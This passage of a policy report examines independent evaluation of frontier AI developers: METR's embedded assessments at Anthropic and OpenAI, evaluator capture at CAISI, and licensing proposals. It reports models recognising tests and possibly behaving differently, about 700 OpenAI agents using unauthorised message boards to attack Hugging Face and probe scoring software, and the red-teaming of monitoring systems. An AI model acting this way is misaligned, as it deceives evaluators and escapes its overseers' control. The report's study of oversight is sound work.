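Evaluators also need time to use the access they have, as US AISI and UK AISI found with OpenAI's o1. METR later had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had been given for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more work would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

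A short test tends to make a model look less capable than it is, because evaluators who run out of time may miss an ability that the model has but are much less likely to find one that it lacks. In a test for dangerous abilities, this error makes release more likely.

More time doesn't help much if the model behaves differently during tests. Gujarat's factories could prepare for an audit because they knew the date, but a model needs no advance notice if it can recognise a test from the wording of the task or from its surroundings. During one phase of o3's training, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite.

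These figures count only cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. A model could detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave normally. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, and they can also compare test results with the company's internal records of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside the developer with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues identify METR's March 2026 work at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment at a frontier AI developer. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its AI agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to those systems, and its staff answered questions throughout.

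Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the announcement. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model. METR later described one problem as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody attempted the same work from outside, so the exercise does not show how many of the problems a remote evaluator would have missed.

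In October METR announced the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities. Both companies had reason to look for such faults themselves but had apparently missed some.

The Anthropic exercise involved only one person and part of the company's systems, and METR does not report testing what staff do after a monitor raises an alarm. Companies also change their monitoring constantly, so a result from March may not describe the system in use by summer. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently instead of visiting occasionally.

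### Six days at OpenAI

METR returned to embedded work after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and one person from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days between late July and mid-August. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with questions and gaps in the data.

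At first the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196, which covered most of the agents that had communicated through an improvised message board. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. For example, the investigators had assumed that a word in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name. A report published after two days would probably have contained that mistake.

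They found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring software worked. A log of only their actions would have been weak evidence of that motive.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, even though OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. In such a case, giving evaluators the same access as employees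 is not enough.

Three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable" and expects that some of their errors remain in the report.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the independent investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand or checked its claims. Because the two appeared together, readers could easily have assumed that the investigators vouched for OpenAI's account.

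### The September 2026 commitments

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. The team would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a looser commitment than employee-like access.

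Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). By early December, METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

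OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four evaluators, each with a specific job:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
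- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will analyse activity inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program's access as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the program. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it considers necessary for a particular assessment, which can include source code, checkpoints and training data. An evaluator with access to one training run may have to ask permission before following up something unexpected, which an employee with general access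 could do without asking.

### Who decides what readers learn?

Publication has been another point of dispute. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the work's broad scope and terms. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

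Anthropic can also require METR to remove some sensitive material. But it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's offhand remark treated as fact. But conversations are one of the main advantages of working on site, because staff know about problems that nobody has written down. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what was withheld.

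An evaluator who has seen a whole document can tell readers whether the parts withheld from them matter. METR (2026) did this after reviewing an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement about information that the companies had removed. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but that is better than trusting the company's.

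### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works in their offices may learn trade secrets by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation about an unrelated project. A leak could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. Thieves also target evaluators. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

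Working on site can reduce the risk of theft, because evaluators can use the developer's own machines instead of reaching its systems over the internet. They may therefore see more than remote testers with less danger of a leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same permissions as staff who do similar work, logging what they do, and screening any material they take away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. US law already bars some senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they have supervised. If the waiting period is strict enough, an evaluator might be less likely than an employee to carry secrets to a rival, since employees can sometimes move to one directly.

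The legal risks are harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer could similarly use a frank evaluation against it. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out.

Evaluators could limit the legal risk by promising to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Developers could correct factual errors before publication and publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. These clauses would probably persuade more companies to take part, but would also let them hide bad results, as drug companies did by leaving unfavourable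 trials unpublished.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Most private evaluators work inside a company only as long as the company lets them. Those who can see more lose more if it asks them to leave. DOT&E has less of this problem because the law requires the armed services to give it their records.

METR acknowledged the pressure in a footnote to its OpenAI report, writing that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. Adan and colleagues would count even that as a partial loss of control, because a supplier can withdraw it. They also cite earlier work arguing that researchers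 who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could end their access, even if nobody censors them.

Gyges argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but an evaluator without authority can still publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's risk report on the danger of AI speeding up its own development did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the analysis and to the weight Anthropic put on a survey about how people used its models.

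Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so an evaluator that criticizes a company does not always lose access. But this is one evaluator and one company, and METR may have left other criticisms unpublished. Anthropic also left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, the same month that Amodei promised to embed evaluators. In both cases, Anthropic itself decided whether to give the evaluator access.

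Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on terms before the work starts. A developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body. Publishing the terms would make it harder for a company to reduce access quietly, but the company could still end the agreement.

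METR also gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so some of what evaluators learn when a company voluntarily gives them access may help a regulator that can get access without the company's permission.

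## How do evaluators lose their independence?

An independent evaluator can gradually become captured without anyone breaking a rule. METR admits that it needs good relations with AI companies, which is a mild case of this problem. The pressure may come from the industry being tested or from the evaluator's political superiors, and protecting against one can increase exposure to the other. For instance, moving evaluators from a developer's payroll to a government department puts them under a politician who can cut their budget.

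### Six routes to capture

Money is the most familiar threat to evaluators' independence. Evaluators who depend on a developer's fees have reason to please it, and the auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more accurately under a system in which plants no longer hired or paid them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside evaluators the companies select. That overlooks the government institutes but fairly describes most private evaluation. A government can apply similar pressure through an evaluator's budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan.

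Evaluators can also lose their independence by relying on developers for access to models, since an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose access to the next model. METR has acknowledged that it depends on developers in this way, and CAISI does too.

The effect of job moves on independence is harder to judge. Evaluators who hope to join a developer may go easy on it, and those who have just left one may still share its assumptions or hold a grudge against it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) mostly found the opposite among lawyers at the US financial regulator, where those who later left for private law firms had tended to be more aggressive. The difference may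 lie in what the future employer wants. A patent applicant gains from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants someone who wins cases, and an AI developer might want either quality in an evaluator.

Evaluators can also lose their independence by relying on the developer's expertise. If only the developer's engineers understand a system, the evaluator has to learn about it from them and may adopt their view of what could go wrong. This can happen without bribes or threats, and the evaluator may not notice it.

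A company or ministry that can block an evaluator's reports can control what everyone else learns from them without interfering with the evaluator's work, by releasing only the flattering ones.

Whoever controls appointments can replace an evaluator who causes trouble, but seldom needs to, because one dismissal gives the remaining staff a reason to be careful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E used both this power and control of the budget.

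### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before US airlines can fly it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these representatives and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own.

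The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on. At first it delegated 28 of 87 plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

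An international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency had been too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about it, to assess Boeing's work on the system independently. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer review if they had known the details. It also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on some of its employees acting for the FAA.

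The House transportation committee's investigators found more evidence of this pressure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

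The committee also criticised FAA managers for sometimes siding with Boeing against their own specialists. In one case, FAA engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a shattered engine, but managers let Boeing go ahead without it.

A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue, with improvements. The FAA had used company representatives for decades while flying became much safer, and government engineers could have missed the same fault. But the representatives at Boeing knew something important and did not tell the FAA, which had become too dependent on the company to find out by other means.

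In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its rules. The FAA must now approve each representative, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA may not delegate checks on certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. The law also forbids supervisors from interfering with representatives' work.

An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, especially in decisions about pay and furloughs. Boeing continued to pay these employees after both the law and the reorganisation.

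### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had tried a more drastic remedy in the nuclear industry. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and licensed the reactors. It separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners. By the early 1970s critics had plenty of evidence that this separation was not enough. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety rules.

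The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development. The act also gave the NRC a research office so it could check the industry's technical claims for itself.

The split removed an obvious conflict of duties, but the regulators kept their staff, rules and habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

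The problem persisted in 2001, when the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. After the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost of an early shutdown to the owner had influenced the decision. These cases show that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry may still give too much weight to that industry's finances. They don't prove that the split failed, because nobody can say how a single commission with both jobs would have behaved.

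The companies the NRC regulates fund most of its budget through fees, but the law requires them to pay and they cannot choose another regulator. A company therefore can't reward a lenient inspector with more business.

The split did little to protect the NRC from the president. In June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners, without giving a reason, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

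CAISI, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, has a mixture of duties similar to the one critics objected to in the old Atomic Energy Commission. It evaluates American models, serves as the industry's main contact in government, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth. An unfavourable report on a leading American model could make it harder for CAISSI to work with the industry and to represent US interests abroad. The pressure that became public in 2026, however, came from the government.

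### CAISI's year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Fall, and quotes an official who said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer says he was four days into the job.

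If the Post's account is correct, hostility to one company is a likelier motive than concern about a conflict of interest, though this is an inference. The public explanation did not mention a conflict of interest. A conflict-of-interest rule would also apply to every developer, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Still, a government could have a good reason not to want a director who had just left a company it tests.

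Later in May, the Commerce Department removed from its website the May 5 announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* relays a Reuters report that the link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's site, which did not give the details. Two people familiar with CAISI's work later told Transformer that the testing was continuing.

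In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order on classified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources and identified the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI could still test models and share its results inside the government. However, Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market, and that the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Being ignored is a different problem from capture, because an evaluator whose superiors ignore it may still be reporting honestly.

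CAISI continued to publish some work during the pause. In July it released assessments of two Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with UK AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A list on the NIST website also includes a later item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and guidance issued under the center's new name. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But every model assessment on the list since June concerns a Chinese model. CAISI had rarely published full assessments of American models before the pause either, so the list cannot show how many reports the pause held back.

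Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on October 12, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier to help manage the center, which would be around the time Burns left. In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously,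 told the Associated Press in the story published by ABC News that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

### Security, coordination and the objections

The administration's supporters have two main arguments, one for secrecy and one for bringing the center closer to the White House. The Journal reported that the June pause followed growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Published details could help attackers, as with the classified benchmarks. But the Kimi K3 assessment shows that officials could publish some of this information safely enough for their own purposes. According to the assessment, the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, took full control of the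 target in 20 of 41 hacking tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Similar summaries of individual American models might have satisfied both sides.

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The Associated Press adds that some people think this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's tests apparently made little difference in June, so its staff might welcome having more influence. But they would also be working for the officials with the most to lose politically from an awkward finding.

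Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. If that happened, the two forms of capture would be hard to tell apart, because the industry would be influencing the evaluator through the officials who oversee it. However, not all of the industry favours a weak evaluator, and OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI shortly before the June pause.

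Members of both parties in Congress objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the administration's security work and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

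Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more critical. In an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked the department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing web page and the block on reports. Khanna treated both departures as White House dismissals, although the department had described Fall's as planned. He also complained that CAISI's recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan.

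Both letters discuss competition with China at length, but neither directly asks what CAISI has found about American models. A government that wants its own industry to succeed has the most reason to withhold those findings.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Officials were traditionally protected from political pressure by being placed on independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The case began when Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

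Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises part of it. In his view the FTC does, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's commissioners from such removal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice and left lower courts to deal with the chaos.

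The ruling probably applies to dozens of other commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no comparable history. If Congress gave it power to license models or fine developers, the president could probably remove its members without cause.

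An office that only tests models and publishes its findings might have more protection from dismissal. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an older case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". It did not say which testing offices, if any, lack executive power. If the distinction holds, Congress could better protect an evaluator from dismissal only by limiting it to warning people about dangerous models, without the power to stop them.

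The ruling makes little direct difference to the evaluators described so far. The president could already dismiss DOT&E's director. CAISI's directors never had this protection, and the Commerce Department had replaced Burns two months before the Court ruled. The ruling could matter more for the staff who run the tests. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, called the ruling's language on removing subordinates "extraordinarily broad" and noted that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents still protect these staff, and the Court did not decide whether presidents can dismiss them directly.

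The Federation of American Scientists expects the ruling to significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. Roberts argues that officials protected from the president are not free of politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. Republicans quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the decision would make agencies more accountable to voters. This accountability argument is strongest for officials who make policy, since voters can reasonably decide how much risk to accept from AI. It is weaker for evaluators, because an election cannot settle whether a model solved 20 hacking tasks or 30.

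Congress can still protect the findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedures. A requirement like DOT&E's, that Congress receive the same report as the Secretary, does not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal. The requirement would be less useful, though, if the president could appoint a director who wrote milder reports.

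### Telling capture from supervision

Every government evaluator answers to someone, and most of the instructions they receive are legitimate. An elected government can decide that biological weapons deserve more attention than censorship, replace a poor manager or keep a dangerous detail secret. An instruction is capture only if it serves someone's interests at the expense of an accurate report. Capture and supervision can look the same from outside, so the useful evidence is when officials intervene, whom they treat differently and what happens to the results.

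| Evidence | Ordinary supervision | Capture | CAISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials set the rules before they know the results | Officials step in after an unwelcome result | The pause came with a new order; whether a particular result prompted it is unknown |
| Equal treatment | The same rules cover every developer | Some developers get gentler or harsher treatment | Assessments published since June cover only Chinese models |
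| Changes to drafts | Reviewers correct errors and remove secrets | Reviewers soften or delete conclusions | No altered finding has come to light |
| Reasons | Officials explain a decision and apply the reason consistently | Reasons are missing or do not fit the decision | Officials gave reasons for some decisions but not for removing the web page |

On this evidence, political officials took control of CAISI's leadership and of much of what it could publish, but nobody has shown that they changed a finding. The focus on Chinese models could reflect a wish to protect American companies. It could also reflect a genuine security policy, because American developers give CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, while anyone can download the Chinese models.

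A second evaluator's results would help distinguish between these explanations. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have muted its findings, but it also has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, and it may have reported faults that the companies or the government kept private. If both institutes tested the same version of a model and recorded their results before any official saw them, a later gap between CAISI's records and its published report would be much harder to explain away.

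The best evidence is probably already in the government's files. Investigators could compare CAISI's drafts with the versions its superiors approved, and check whether the reports those superiors held back were less favourable to American companies than the ones they released. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports but did not ask to see them.

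## Which arrangements could keep frontier AI evaluators independent?

Officials can pressure an evaluator inside government, and customers can pressure a private one. Four designs for frontier AI evaluation try to limit one pressure or the other. Congress could create a government test office and protect it by law. A government could license private evaluators, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). A clearinghouse could collect fees from developers and choose their evaluators. Developers could also keep hiring their own auditors, but under published standards.

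American lawmakers have so far preferred private evaluators. The table shows the main laws and proposals, along with the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

| Measure | Status | Must developers use an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026; rules for designating IVOs due by January 1, 2028 | No |
| Connecticut's IVO pilot | Runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 | No |
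| Illinois's SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, large developers every year |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary | Signatories must, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Yes, very large developers at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the Great American AI Act draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The original draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years,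 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a federal law could replace some state rules before they have been tried.

### A government office protected by law

DOT&E's statute shows how an AI version of the office could work, though none of these measures would create one. Congress would name the office in law, give it a separate budget, and require developers to hand over models and records before release. The office would choose its own tests and send the same report to the responsible secretary and to committees in Congress. The developer could attach a reply but not edit the report. The public would get a version without details that would help an attacker.

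The closest proposals would use federally funded research and development centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a new center under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate AI models. It argues that the center could recruit from the same talent pool as industry, which an ordinary government office struggles to do.

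In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists also proposed using existing centers to assess models under President Trump's June order on classified hacking tests. It suggested centers including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still decide which models the order covers, but someone outside the NSA could catch a mistake in the NSA's standard.

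Political control is the main weakness of this design. A president can probably dismiss the head of an office with the power to block a model, and a secretary can cut the office's staff. A research center gives only limited protection, because a secretary can also halt its work, as Pete Hegseth did with DOT&E's outside analysts.

Supporters can reply that a law can protect a report even when it cannot protect the person who signs it, since the 2025 cuts did not change DOT&E's duty to send Congress the same report it sends the Secretary. This is only partly convincing, because a small or frightened office may write fewer and milder reports.

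### Private evaluators with a government licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license and oversee IVOs, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The department would have 180 days to write the rules. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and it could lose the licence for a material misrepresentation or for losing that independence. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that "very large" developers would have to use an IVO, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted material.

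The bill separates judging a safety plan from checking that a company follows it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says an IVO would assess whether a very large developer's plan would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Each large developer would also need an auditor to certify that it complies with its own plan. Without the IVO's assessment, a developer could write a weak plan, follow it and pass its audit.

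Both federal proposals put licensing inside the Commerce Department. The June draft gave the job to the director of CAISI (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two months earlier, the department had replaced a newly chosen CAISI director within days. Officials could influence this system by deciding who gets a licence, without altering any finding.

California's law applies the same idea more loosely. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The 2028 deadline applies to the agency's rules, so the first designations may come later. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers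 from competing AI companies, who know the systems well but have an interest in how strict the rules are.

An early version of the California bill would have created a legal presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. This makes leniency less valuable to developers, but it also gives them less reason to hire an IVO.

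Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) will let the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The state can reject an application, but its officials may have little basis for challenging a specialist's definition. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises against letting IVOs decide which risks call for regulation, partly because people would suspect the IVOs of pursuing an ideology.

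According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), a developer that took part in the pilot could use its verification as evidence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage, but not if it had acted recklessly or misled the IVO. It could not use the verification against the state's attorney general. The state could revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model caused harm that exposed a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then they may know how many companies joined, but probably not whether verification prevented any harm.

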